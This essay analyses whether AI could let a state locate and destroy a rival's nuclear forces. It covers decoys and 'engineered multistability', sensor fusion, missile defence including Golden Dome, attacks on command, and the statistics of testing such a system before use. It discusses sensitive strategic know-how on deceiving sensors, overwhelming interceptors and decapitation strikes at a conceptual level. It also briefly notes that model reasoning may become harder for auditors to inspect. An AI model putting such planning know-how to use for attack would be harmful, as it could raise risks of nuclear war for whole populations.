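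The second premise is that the hider can also use AI, and has better information to give it. A state can measure its own launchers from every angle and run simulated attacks on them to see which countermeasures work, while the attacker has only incomplete and possibly false observations. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, imagine a "fog of war machine", software that plans deception automatically. RAND developed the idea in a report that Geist co-wrote, Burdette and colleagues' *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). According to ScienceBlog's summary, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, such software would direct swarms of decoys, time movements to gaps in satellite coverage, generate false radio traffic, and reveal some real forces when doing so would add to the confusion.

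Military deception has usually been much less systematic. Geist and Blumenthal recall that British planners in the Second World War went about it rather like students playing a hoax, yet they persuaded Germany to expect the Allied landing at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy. A modern planner need not make the enemy believe a particular lie. Karadeniz's review *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025) describes Geist's idea of "engineered multistability", in which the observer sees several reasonable interpretations but can't confirm any of them. A missile force might achieve this by sending real launchers and decoys out of the same garages on similar journeys, and by adding odd features to the real launchers so that they look fake.

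### Is the picture too hard to compute?

Geist's third premise comes from theoretical computer science. Many different arrangements of forces could have produced the same sensor readings, and the attacker's computer has to find the right one. More data rules out some arrangements but also requires more computation. ScienceBlog reports that RAND calls the general problem of combining such data NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

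Suppose a satellite photographs 20 identical vehicles twice, an hour apart. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match the first set of positions to the second, but a standard algorithm finds the best match in a fraction of a second. With three or more sets of pictures, the general problem becomes NP-hard, though most cases are still easy in practice. For example, if the vehicles are many kilometres apart and have moved only a few hundred metres between pictures, there is only one plausible match.

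Lin makes the general objection that the hardness result concerns the worst possible case, which a commander may never meet, and that a computer can look for an approximate answer, which may take far less work. Geist and Blumenthal reply that a hider could exploit the flaws of approximate methods. An enemy can indeed create hard cases on purpose, for instance by bringing many similar vehicles together at one place and then letting them separate.

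But in that situation the attacker mainly lacks information. If one launcher and four identical decoys enter a tunnel and five vehicles come out, each has a 20 per cent chance of being the launcher, and unlimited computing power would not change that. Worst-case hardness is therefore the weakest part of Geist's argument. It rules out a guarantee that software will always work, but gives little indication of how often it will fail. The argument from unreliable data would hold even if someone found a fast algorithm for every NP-hard problem.

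However, approximation, like pattern-of-life analysis, is better suited to damage limitation than to a splendid first strike, because a method that quickly located 95 of 100 launchers would still miss five.

### Do more sensors defeat decoys?

A decoy that looks real on camera may look wrong on radar, give off too little heat or leave shallow tracks because it is too light. If the attacker in the first example applies four independent tests to each suspected launcher, and a decoy has a 50 per cent chance of passing each one, only about 6 per cent of decoys will pass all four, or 25 out of 400. That would help the attacker greatly and defeat a programme of cheap inflatable decoys.

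The tests will also reject some real launchers. If a real one passes each test 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all 100 pass every test is about 2 per cent. Even poor decoys therefore force the attacker to choose between wasting warheads on fakes and leaving some real weapons untouched.

The owner can also make decoys that resemble real vehicles to several types of sensor at once. Defense One reports that Chinese writers recommend coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle's radar and heat signatures, and even its engine vibration. One Chinese company sells full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. The most convincing decoy is a real launcher with a canister that holds no missile but is weighted as if it did. Distant sensors would have no external difference to detect, but the vehicle would be very expensive.

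Sensors of different types can fail together even without deliberate deception. In 2018 an experimental Uber car with a camera, radar and lidar struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues write that two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have been wrong. In the last 5.6 seconds before the impact, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded its record of her movements.

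Uber later changed the software to keep that record, which would have prevented the collision, according to the official investigation. An attacker's software should likewise keep tracking an object whose identity is in doubt instead of starting a new track. That would help against decoys that looked suspicious only at certain moments, but not against decoys that always behaved like launchers.

### Can the attacker learn the deceiver's habits?

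Patterns in how decoys are operated can give them away. Decoy crews may take fewer precautions than real ones, or keep their vehicles away from the workshops that service real missiles. An AI system with years of observations might detect patterns that the planners of the deception had missed. China is also preparing its forces to detect deception. Defense One reports that in 2023 a Chinese air force drone unit added real and fake targets to its drills so that its pilots would learn to tell them apart.

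But to learn which signs matter, the attacker needs to find out which vehicles were decoys. RAND's radar model recovered because the team knew where it had placed the reflectors. In a long conventional war, an army can inspect wrecks, question prisoners and see which targets fire back. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that an attacker would have any such chance to learn and adapt in the days before a nuclear war, and the hider may save its best tricks until then. Geist and Blumenthal add that software for spotting fakes usually needs genuine examples for comparison, which the hider will try to keep scarce.

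A country hiding its weapons can test its decoys against its own satellites and AI, but it does not know exactly what the attacker's can do. Its best decoys might have a flaw it has never noticed, and a sensible attacker who found the flaw would keep it secret. If AI gives one side much better analysis than the other, the weaker side may keep relying on decoys that no longer work.

### The asymmetry of doubt

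Neither side can be sure whether a deception works, but this uncertainty favours the hider because the attacker has to be confident before it strikes. Suppose an attacker's software gives a 99 per cent chance that it has located every weapon, but its analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival has a disguise the software would not recognise. The attacker can then be no more than about 89 per cent confident that it has found them all. As with a reserve hidden in tunnels, more data of the same kind will not show whether such a disguise exists.

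The hider can create this doubt without matching the attacker's technology. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that many countermeasures are fairly low-tech, and that even driving launchers faster greatly increases the area an attacker has to search. Decoys can add to the doubt even if the hider isn't sure they will work, as long as the attacker can't rule it out.

However, deception deters an attacker only if the attacker suspects it. An enemy that never suspects a disguise will remain confident and may strike. The state could then retaliate with its surviving missiles, but deterrence would already have failed. A state that relies on deception therefore has reason to let its rivals know that it has decoys and disguised launchers, while concealing which vehicles they are. Geist and Blumenthal note that deception can misdirect an attacker's strikes but gives no protection against those that land.

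Decoys that the owner plans to deploy in a crisis would not protect against a surprise attack in peacetime, which Pimpale considers the most technically feasible kind. To guard against one, the owner has to keep some launchers dispersed or shuffle real and fake ones between shelters even in peacetime, which costs money and gives the attacker more chances to study them.

The asymmetry is weakest when the attacker has a source of information that bypasses the sensors. An officer who knew which 100 of 500 apparently identical vehicles carried missiles could defeat the whole decoy programme by giving the attacker a list, and an intercepted order to the real crews might be nearly as useful. The attacker would still have to decide whether the officer was honest, because planting false agents is an old form of deception, but a message that independently confirmed the list would remove much of the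 doubt. The attacker would also have to be able to identify the listed vehicles after they moved, and an officer in the missile force might know nothing about where the submarines were.

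## What a state could do with incomplete knowledge

An attacker that cannot locate all of a rival's weapons might still locate most of them. Strategists have disagreed since the 1960s about how much that would be worth.

### Two cities or twenty

Some scholars, most prominently the political scientists Robert Jervis, who wrote *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1985), and Charles Glaser, hold that a few surviving weapons deter about as well as many. They argue that once two countries can each destroy the other in retaliation, a condition called mutual assured destruction, it hardly matters which has more weapons left, because no political goal is worth even a small part of the damage. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that a decision leading to one hydrogen bomb hitting one city in a leader's own country would be a catastrophic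 blunder, and that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history".

The damage-limitation school replies that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American governments have long taken this view, though fewer academics share it. Lieber and Press defend it, as do Brendan Green and Austin Long, who wrote the history of the hunt for Soviet missiles and submarines. Both schools argue their case in *The Limits of Damage Limitation*, an exchange of letters by Green, Long and colleagues (2017). The political scientist Matthew Kroenig gives the simplest argument there, that any president would want to protect as much of the country as possible and that there is no threshold beyond which saving lives stops mattering.

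Green and Long add a political argument. Like Jervis, they treat a nuclear crisis as a competition in risk-taking. Every step in a crisis carries some chance of all-out war, and the side that can tolerate more of this risk tends to prevail. A country that expects to survive such a war badly damaged but still functioning can tolerate more risk than one that expects to be destroyed. This advantage only requires the weaker side to believe that its opponent has a reasonable chance, not a certainty, of limiting the damage.

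Glaser and Fetter (2016) point out in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* that the two schools are partly answering different questions. Deterrence depends on whether a leader would choose an action that risked retaliation. Damage limitation matters when war already seems likely and the leader is comparing a possible first strike by the enemy with certain retaliation by whatever enemy weapons survive a first strike of his own. In the late 1960s the US defense secretary told President Johnson that if American deaths fell from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million, the Soviet Union would lose its deterrent. Glaser and Fetter think this was probably wrong, since it is hard to name anything a president would do at the risk of 10 million deaths but not of 120 million. They accept that a war that killed 10 million Americans would be much less terrible than one that killed 120 million.

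### How much of China's force is enough?

Glaser belongs to the first school, but he and Fetter take the second seriously enough to calculate what damage limitation against China would require. They use a range. At the lower end, ten Chinese warheads hit ten American cities. Ten 200-kiloton warheads on the centres of the ten largest cities would effectively end economic activity in metropolitan areas that produce more than a third of the country's output. At the upper end, 40 "equivalent megatons" would kill about 20 per cent of the population. A warhead's equivalent megatonnage is its yield in megatons raised to the power of two-thirds, because the area an explosion devastates grows more slowly than its yield. A 300-kiloton warhead therefore counts as about 0.45.

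In 2016 the United States could keep the damage below the upper end by destroying China's 20 or so missile silos. It probably could not keep it below the lower end, because China's 25 mobile missiles that could reach American cities were likely to survive once dispersed. Glaser and Fetter expected the United States to nearly lose the ability to keep damage below even the upper end when China had about 100 such mobile missiles, which was then forecast for 2030.

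China has 132 long-range mobile launchers. If all of them survived, 80 per cent of their missiles worked and each delivered one 300-kiloton warhead, the total would be about 47 equivalent megatons, before counting any silos or submarines. To keep the number of arriving warheads below ten without missile defence, an attacker would have to destroy at least 120 of the launchers, or 91 per cent. That is far less demanding than destroying them all, and pattern-of-life analysis, which found 80 per cent of launchers in the earlier example, comes fairly close. But if a single Chinese submarine with 12 missiles also survived, the attacker would have to destroy every mobile launcher to stay below ten.

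Glaser and Fetter concluded that the United States should stop trying to preserve its ability to limit damage from a Chinese nuclear attack. They expected China to win the technical competition, and they thought the attempt would strain relations and give both sides reasons to use nuclear weapons early. Green and Long object that this analysis ignores how the United States could respond to China's countermeasures. Glaser and Fetter accept the point but reply that China is rich and advanced enough to keep up. They also allow that damage limitation may be worthwhile against a small arsenal. China's growth since then supports their forecast, but they assumed the two competitors were roughly matched, and a large American lead in AI would weaken that assumption.

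### Intercepting what survives

Missile defence could stop missiles that the attacker failed to find. If the defence intercepts each warhead with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that it stops all *n* warheads is 0.8ⁿ.

| Warheads fired | Chance that none gets through | Average number that get through | Interception rate needed for a 95% chance that none does |
|---|---|---|---|
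| 5 | 33% | 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 (one Chinese submarine, at one warhead per missile) | 7% | 2.4 | 99.6% |
| 15 | 3.5% | 3 | 99.7% |
| 40 (one British submarine) | 0.01% | 8 | 99.9% |
| 90 (one American submarine) | almost zero | 18 | 99.94% |

Winter-Levy says that a submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. An American submarine with 20 missiles would need ten warheads on each to carry that many, about twice the current average. At the current average it would carry about 90, which hardly changes the conclusion, because a defence that stopped 80 per cent of them would still let 18 through.

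A second layer of defence helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. Two layers that each stop 80 per cent of warheads let through 4 per cent, which raises the chance of stopping all 15 from 3.5 to 54 per cent. But if both layers rely on the same sensors, a decoy that fools one will probably fool the other.

The existing American system is much weaker than the one in the table. Glaser and Fetter counted 44 ground-based interceptors, built to stop a few North Korean missiles, and gave each a 30 per cent chance of hitting a Chinese warhead. If China launched 20 missiles and the United States fired two interceptors at each, about ten warheads would arrive.

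The same system looks more useful after a fairly successful first strike. If an attacker destroyed 90 per cent of China's 132 long-range mobile launchers, 13 would survive and perhaps ten would launch successfully. If the attacker then fired four interceptors at each warhead, two or three warheads would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all ten would be about 6 per cent. A defence built for North Korea worries China because the few missiles left after an attack on a large force may resemble a small country's whole arsenal.

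Those calculations leave out decoys. Ground-based interceptors hit warheads as they coast through space, where a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it. Suppose a defender has 30 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If 15 warheads arrive, the defender can fire two interceptors at each, and about three warheads get through. If each warhead travels with four decoys that the defender cannot distinguish from it, the defender faces 75 objects and can fire at only 30 of them, so about 12 warheads get through.

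AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but the attacker would have little reliable data on decoys that its rival had never shown. The rival could also blind the sensors. Glaser and Fetter explain that a one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would ionise a region about 440 kilometres across, and that the early-warning radars could not accurately track anything behind it. They think it extremely unlikely that the United States could build an effective defence of this type against a capable opponent that adapted to it.

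### Interceptors in orbit and Golden Dome

A defence could avoid the decoys by hitting a missile while its engines are burning, before it releases anything. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes space-based interceptors as satellites that would ram missiles at this stage. The engines burn for only a few minutes, so an interceptor must already be nearby, but most of those in orbit are over the wrong part of the earth at any moment. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says that reliably stopping even one North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors. Stopping 12 similar missiles fired by a submarine in quick succession from one place could take about twelve times as many.

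Pimpale thinks AI could make that many interceptors affordable. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defender loses the race until AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. But if each extra missile fired from the same area requires 1,600 more interceptors in orbit, the defender still spends $160 million to counter a $1 million missile. Real long-range missiles cost far more than $1 million, which narrows the gap, and faster interceptors would narrow it further. A thorough first strike would help the defender most, because a few launchers firing at different times and places are much easier to stop than one large salvo.

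The United States is now trying to build a system of this kind, Golden Dome. President Trump's order of January 2025 called for protection against missiles from every adversary, including Russia and China, but the programme's first aim is more modest. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that it would give priority to stopping "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due in 2028, mostly connects existing defences. The second, due in 2035, depends on new technology such as directed-energy weapons. Twelve contractors have passed initial ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027. A constellation of these interceptors does not yet exist (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors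 in orbit*, 2026).

Golden Dome's cost and funding are in dispute. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would carry out Trump's whole order. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Congress has provided nearly $25 billion so far and that the Pentagon asked for most of the following year's money through a one-off bill. Senate appropriators objected in November and proposed $9.4 billion on top of the regular request of about $400 million. Lamb and Grego (2026) reject the project outright in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. Even on the Pentagon's schedule, the full system is nine years away.

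A rival could also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and Winter-Levy notes that a state could release underwater drones near a port or smuggle a weapon into the country beforehand. An attacker relying on missile defences would therefore still need to know about every weapon that does not travel by missile.

### Attacks on command

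An attacker might try to stop anyone from giving the order to fire, instead of finding hundreds of launchers. Glaser and Fetter point out that if only one leader could give the order, a small attack that killed or isolated that leader could disable the entire force.

Green and Long think authoritarian governments are especially exposed, because they worry about unauthorised use and keep tight control over their weapons. Soviet leaders refused to delegate launch authority and required at least three members of the high command to approve a launch. Glaser and Fetter agree that China faced serious problems in 2016 but think it could solve them by moving its leaders, giving commanders launch authority in advance or launching on warning. Letting more people launch weapons makes an attack on the leadership less useful, but also makes an unauthorised launch more likely.

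Completely cutting off a large nuclear power's leaders from their nuclear forces would be very hard. Lalwani says the American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries' bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. AI could help an attacker track mobile command posts. Winter-Levy sees cyber operations as the most plausible way for AI to matter, but also the hardest to assess, since defenders will use AI too.

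Disruption might at least delay retaliation, so that the attacker would not have to destroy every weapon at once. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests a delay of minutes or hours. On land, a few hours might allow several more satellite passes, although crews that lost contact would have good reason to scatter. At sea, the gain would be tiny. In Stefanick's example, two hunters searching each submarine's patrol area for an extra day would have only a 1.6 per cent chance of finding a given submarine in that time.

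Some states have also arranged to retaliate without their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate, which an attacker cannot block because it is already on board. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which was designed to trigger retaliation if the national leadership appeared to be gone. Killing the leaders of a state with such a system would help to trigger the retaliation the attacker wanted to prevent.

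A defender could also protect its weapons by launching them on warning of an attack, but the attacker could shorten that warning by firing from close by. Pimpale estimates that a submarine-launched missile on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. Interfering with the warning system might also delay the decision to launch, but a government whose sensors failed during a crisis could take the failure as a sign of attack.

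### Coercion without a strike

A state might benefit from a partial ability to disarm a rival without using it. Pimpale expects the ability to disarm rivals to give a state enormous leverage in negotiations. In Green and Long's theory, even a fair chance of limiting the damage to itself in a nuclear war could help a state make its rival back down earlier in a crisis. Glaser and Fetter accept the logic but expect the effect to be small as long as the stronger side would still suffer terrible losses.

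The historical evidence is disputed. Kroenig reports that no nuclear-armed state has ever used a military threat to demand concessions from a state with a superior nuclear force. This fits the theory, but there have been few pairs of nuclear rivals, and the weaker ones may have had other reasons for caution. It also doesn't show that inferior states give in when superior ones threaten them. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2013 that nuclear-armed states were no more successful than other states at extracting concessions by threatening force.

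North Korea is an even stronger counterexample than Russia to the idea that superiority brings obedience. Winter-Levy says that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, yet have had little success in coercing it.

A more patient state could make a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers this approach but warns that nobody can reliably predict which demand will be one too many, since that may depend on domestic politics or a leader's sense of honour.

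Coercion also conflicts with secrecy. If the advantage comes from software that finds launchers in existing data, a rival may not know the software exists and so has no reason to yield. Proving it works, for instance by listing the current positions of 50 launchers, would tell the rival which launchers to move and which habits to change. The rival might also dismiss the list as a lucky guess or trust that its other launchers remained hidden. If so, the stronger state would have to back down or carry out an attack it had hoped only to threaten.

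## Why the capability cannot be tested before use

A state that believed it could locate all of a rival's nuclear weapons would want to test that belief before relying on it, and it could test many parts of the capability. Engineers can point a new radar satellite at their own country's lorries. Analysts can run a recognition model on images that were not in its training data and count the errors. A navy can try to follow one foreign submarine for a whole patrol, as the US Navy did in the Cold War, and analysts can use satellites to watch a rival's missile brigade on exercise.

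These tests leave out the actual task of finding every weapon at the same moment while an enemy that expects an attack uses countermeasures it has held in reserve. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that nobody can test such a capability in advance. Lalwani adds that a state could not be completely certain of its list of weapon locations unless it was also completely certain that it had seen through every countermeasure.

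Some rehearsals are also dangerous. Winter-Levy points out in the same interview that a state can't test malware on a rival's real nuclear command networks, because the test might look like the start of a first strike. Sending attack submarines after every missile submarine at once could look like one too. The search on land is easier to practise because satellites photograph missile bases all the time, and the rival can't tell whether the pictures go into an archive or a targeting system.

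### How many trials it would take

Suppose that in each trial the system has to locate one launcher whose true position the testers know. If it misses a launcher with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the miss rate that would produce such a clean record only 5 per cent of the time, and treat anything higher as ruled out. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

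p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a miss | Highest miss rate not ruled out | Chance of locating all 100 launchers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 99% |

An attacker that wants a 95 per cent chance of locating all 100 launchers has to locate each one 99.95 per cent of the time. Showing that it can do so takes about 6,000 trials without a miss, or about 9,500 if there is one miss. The number of trials without a miss grows in proportion to the number of launchers, to about 12,000 for Russia's 198 long-range mobile launchers and 25,000 for China's 432 long- and intermediate-range ones.

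Tracking 100 launchers would supply six thousand trials in 60 days if the system reported on each launcher daily. The attacker could also treat each day as one trial of the whole task. If the system located all 100 launchers on each of 59 days, the attacker could be 95 per cent confident that its chance of complete success on a similar day was at least 95 per cent. This holds even if one mistake can hide many launchers on the same day, as long as the days are independent. A major power could easily watch quietly for two months.

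Checking the system's answers requires knowing where all 100 launchers were on each test day, and an attacker who knew that would hardly need the system. The test results also apply only if the day of the attack resembles the test days.

### Peacetime trials and wartime conditions

Fifty-nine days in one summer are not 59 independent trials, because the trees are in leaf throughout, the crews follow one training schedule, and the same software analyses every picture. If the software has a flaw that appears only in snow, no number of summer trials would expose this common-mode error.

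Another problem is that developers will retrain the model when a trial reveals a miss. The earlier successful trials tested the old version, so strictly speaking, the count of successes starts again. A model that never changes can build up a long record, but it becomes outdated as the rival keeps changing its launchers and routines.

War would bring a much larger distribution shift than winter. Fetter and Sankaran note that adversaries may not hold realistic peacetime exercises with all of their countermeasures, which makes it hard to be confident that identification and tracking software would work in a war. Adversaries have good reason to hold back, because every rehearsal that a rival's satellites observe gives that rival training data.

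Holding back is also risky for the defender. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a commentary on research into secret weapons, warns that a weapon tends to underperform if its owner never practises with it under realistic conditions, and may not work at all. Decoys that have stayed in a warehouse for ten years might fail in ways their owner would have discovered in one exercise. Such failures would help the attacker, but it can't measure how likely they are.

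More peacetime trials cannot remove the attacker's doubts about measures the rival is saving for wartime. If the attacker's analysts think there is a one-in-five chance that such measures would hide at least one launcher, they cannot put the chance of complete success above 80 per cent, however many trials succeed.

### What an AI system's confidence is worth

An attacker that could not run enough trials might rely on the system's own confidence estimates. These are useful only if the system is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence. Calibration at that level is easy to check, because one report in ten should be wrong. At 99.95 per cent, only one report in 2,000 should be wrong, so distinguishing a calibrated system from an overconfident one again takes thousands of cases with known answers. Calibration can also disappear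 when conditions change, as it did for the Air Force program that was right 25 per cent of the time but estimated that it was right 90 per cent of the time.

Current models are far more capable than that program, but they are less consistent than their usual scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 leading models on 544 questions that most people find easy, many of them about pictures. The questions came in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent. Small differences between models also grew under this stricter scoring, with Claude Opus 5.5 going from 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra to 29.4 points behind.

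Asking several models would not always have helped. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three variants together produced only 11 failures. The models came from three competing companies, so models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. About three-quarters of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and some involved objects partly hidden or overlapped by others. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

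Kelly and colleagues tested general-purpose models without tools, on questions that earlier models had sometimes got wrong. A specialised system for recognising launchers might be much more consistent. General models are also improving quickly. On the strict measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 74 per cent. A future model might answer every question correctly every time, and its developers would know this because they had the answers, but an attacker searching for hidden launchers has no answers to check against.

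The models' hedging was a poor warning of failure. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of the cases they failed, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so even Anthropic's models may not have hedged more often when they were wrong.

Reference answers can be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, found 16 official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible, so a perfect model would have scored about 84 per cent on those questions. Physicists could find the errors by reworking the problems, but analysts who have labelled a convincing decoy as a launcher have no such method, and a model trained on their labels will tend to repeat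 the mistake.

Specialists might try to audit how the system reached its conclusion. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, but Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this text may become a poorer guide as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has shifted from trying to explain them fully to nearer-term safety work, including tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

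The attacker can check some of the system's claims without an audit. If the system reports a launcher in a particular forest clearing, an analyst can look at the picture. But no picture can confirm that there are no launchers anywhere else. To accept that there are none, the attacker has to trust the system's account of its whole search, including the places where it decided not to look again.

### Simulation, red teams and spies

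A simulator could run 6,000 trials in an afternoon, with launchers moving through every kind of terrain and weather. This is an excellent way to find faults, and AI could improve it by inventing tricks that the programmers had not considered, but it is a weaker way to show that no faults remain. A simulation is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the target, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours about copies of command networks, and states guard that knowledge closely. Success against simulated launchers that behave as the attacker expects is therefore no evidence that the system would find real ones that behave differently.

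A more convincing test would use real vehicles. A state could hide 100 of its own lorries on its own territory and let a red team, a group that plays the enemy, protect them however it liked. The searchers would be told nothing in advance. The red team would know where every lorry was, so the testers could check the searchers' results against the true locations, which they don't have when they watch a rival. Each exercise would also test the whole task at once.

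Sixty clean exercises of this kind would be impressive, but they would test the system only against the state's own red teams. If 20 independent red teams had tried to invent a new way to hide and all had failed, then by the rule of three there could still be roughly a 15 per cent chance that the next team of the same quality would succeed. The rival's specialists have probably had more time than any red team, and they know their own roads, tunnels and equipment better.

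Spies could provide the best check. An informant or a hacked computer inside the missile force might reveal the launchers' true positions, which the attacker could compare with the system's list. If the system had already found 300 out of 300 launchers chosen at random, its miss rate would probably be below 1 per cent. This method could expose launchers that never leave their tunnels, which repeated satellite surveys would miss every time. Spies might also steal the plans for wartime deception, which peacetime exercises leave out.

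However, a spy's sample is unlikely to be random. An officer in one brigade sees that brigade's launchers, and a supply database covers the units that draw supplies in the normal way. A government that kept a secret reserve would tell few people about it and might leave it out of the database, so both the spy and the satellites could miss it. Even a perfect score on 300 random positions would be consistent with a miss rate of 1 per cent, and at that rate the chance of locating all 100 launchers is only 37 per cent.

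### Weapons used without a full test

States have used important weapons without a full trial. When the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945, nobody had ever exploded a bomb of that design. The bomb fired one piece of enriched uranium into another inside a gun barrel. The Trinity test three weeks earlier had used a more complicated plutonium design. Physicists thought the uranium bomb was simple enough to trust without a test, and enriched uranium was too scarce to use in one.

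This shows that good theory and tests of the parts can justify confidence in an untested whole. But the physicists were predicting the behaviour of uranium, which is the same in a laboratory as over a city and, unlike an adversary, does not change to defeat the people studying it. They also had to make only one device work, whereas a splendid first strike has to succeed against hundreds of targets. And because Japan had no nuclear weapons, the United States would have lost a bomb and some of its secrets if the device had failed, whereas an attacker who misses one submarine could lose many cities.

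Nuclear deterrents offer a closer parallel, because their owners stake national survival on forces they have never used together. The United States has tested a submarine-launched missile with a live warhead through to detonation only once, in 1962. But retaliation can succeed despite far more failures than a splendid first strike can. If half of the roughly 90 warheads on an American submarine failed, about 45 would still arrive. The same failure rate in a first strike would leave half of the enemy's weapons intact.

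### Concealing or revealing the capability

The need for secrecy makes testing harder. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call a capability clandestine if, unlike a new tank, it may not work at all once the enemy learns about it. Software that finds launchers through their crews' habits is clandestine in this sense, because the crews can change their habits.

American tracking of Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s had the same weakness. The United States kept its success secret because it feared the Soviet Union would respond, for instance by making its submarines quieter. A spy ring then revealed it, the Soviet Union responded, and the United States needed years to regain even part of its ability to track the submarines.

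Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal such a capability if they could replace it with something similar and if they doubt that the rival can counter it. Both conditions seem to have held in 1983, when the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The interception was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their communications. By contrast, the United States did not reveal Canopy Wing, a programme that, according to East German intelligence sources, was meant to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could apparently have fixed the weaknesses the programme relied on fairly easily.

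A system that located every launcher would be more like Canopy Wing. It would be very hard to replace, and a rival could counter it within days.

A state can sometimes avoid the choice by showing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviet Union learn that stealth was real but fed Soviet engineers misleading technical details, and in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for defeating stealth. This approach would probably work less well for a capability to find launchers. To counter stealth, Soviet engineers had to understand it well enough to build a new kind of sensor. But once a missile crew learns that the enemy has located its launcher, it can drive into a tunnel without knowing whether a satellite, a radio intercept or a spy was responsible.

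Keeping the system secret also limits who can examine it. The United States protects its most sensitive projects through special access programmes, which restrict knowledge to a small group. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many players cannot know the details of these projects. One American wargamer called the results "magic pixie dust", because players had to trust that the capability existed and would work. Holmes's warning about unpractised weapons also applies, because commanders who first encounter a system in a crisis will not know its usual mistakes.

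If the secret gets out, the attacker may not notice. A rival that discovered the system could keep moving its known launchers as usual while it built a reserve elsewhere. The system would still find every launcher the attacker knew about, so the attacker would keep recording successful trials.

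## Whether leaders would act on it

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani asked whether the US president would believe a claim that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. Lalwani also asked whether, if he believed it, he would be certain enough to attempt a splendid first strike. Winter-Levy calls the attempt a huge gamble, because the president would be launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief. The gamble's appeal depends on both the odds of success and what the president expects to happen if he waits.

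### A rule for striking or waiting

Striking is better than waiting only if

q × D2 + C < W × D1

The left side is the expected harm from striking. The strike has probability q of missing at least one weapon, in which case the enemy's retaliation does damage D2. C is the harm that striking does even if it succeeds, including deaths abroad and the loss of allies. The right side is the expected harm from waiting, which is the probability W that the enemy will attack anyway multiplied by the damage D1 that attack would do.

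Suppose that a full Chinese attack would kill 100 million Americans and that the few weapons left after a nearly complete American strike would kill 10 million. Suppose the president considers the harm a strike would be sure to cause as bad as 50,000 American deaths. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Chance that the enemy attacks anyway (W) | Average deaths from waiting (W × D1) | Striking is better if the chance of failure (q) is below |
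|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 50,000 | never better |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1 million | 9.5% |
| 5% | 5 million | 49.5% |
| 30% | 30 million | always better |

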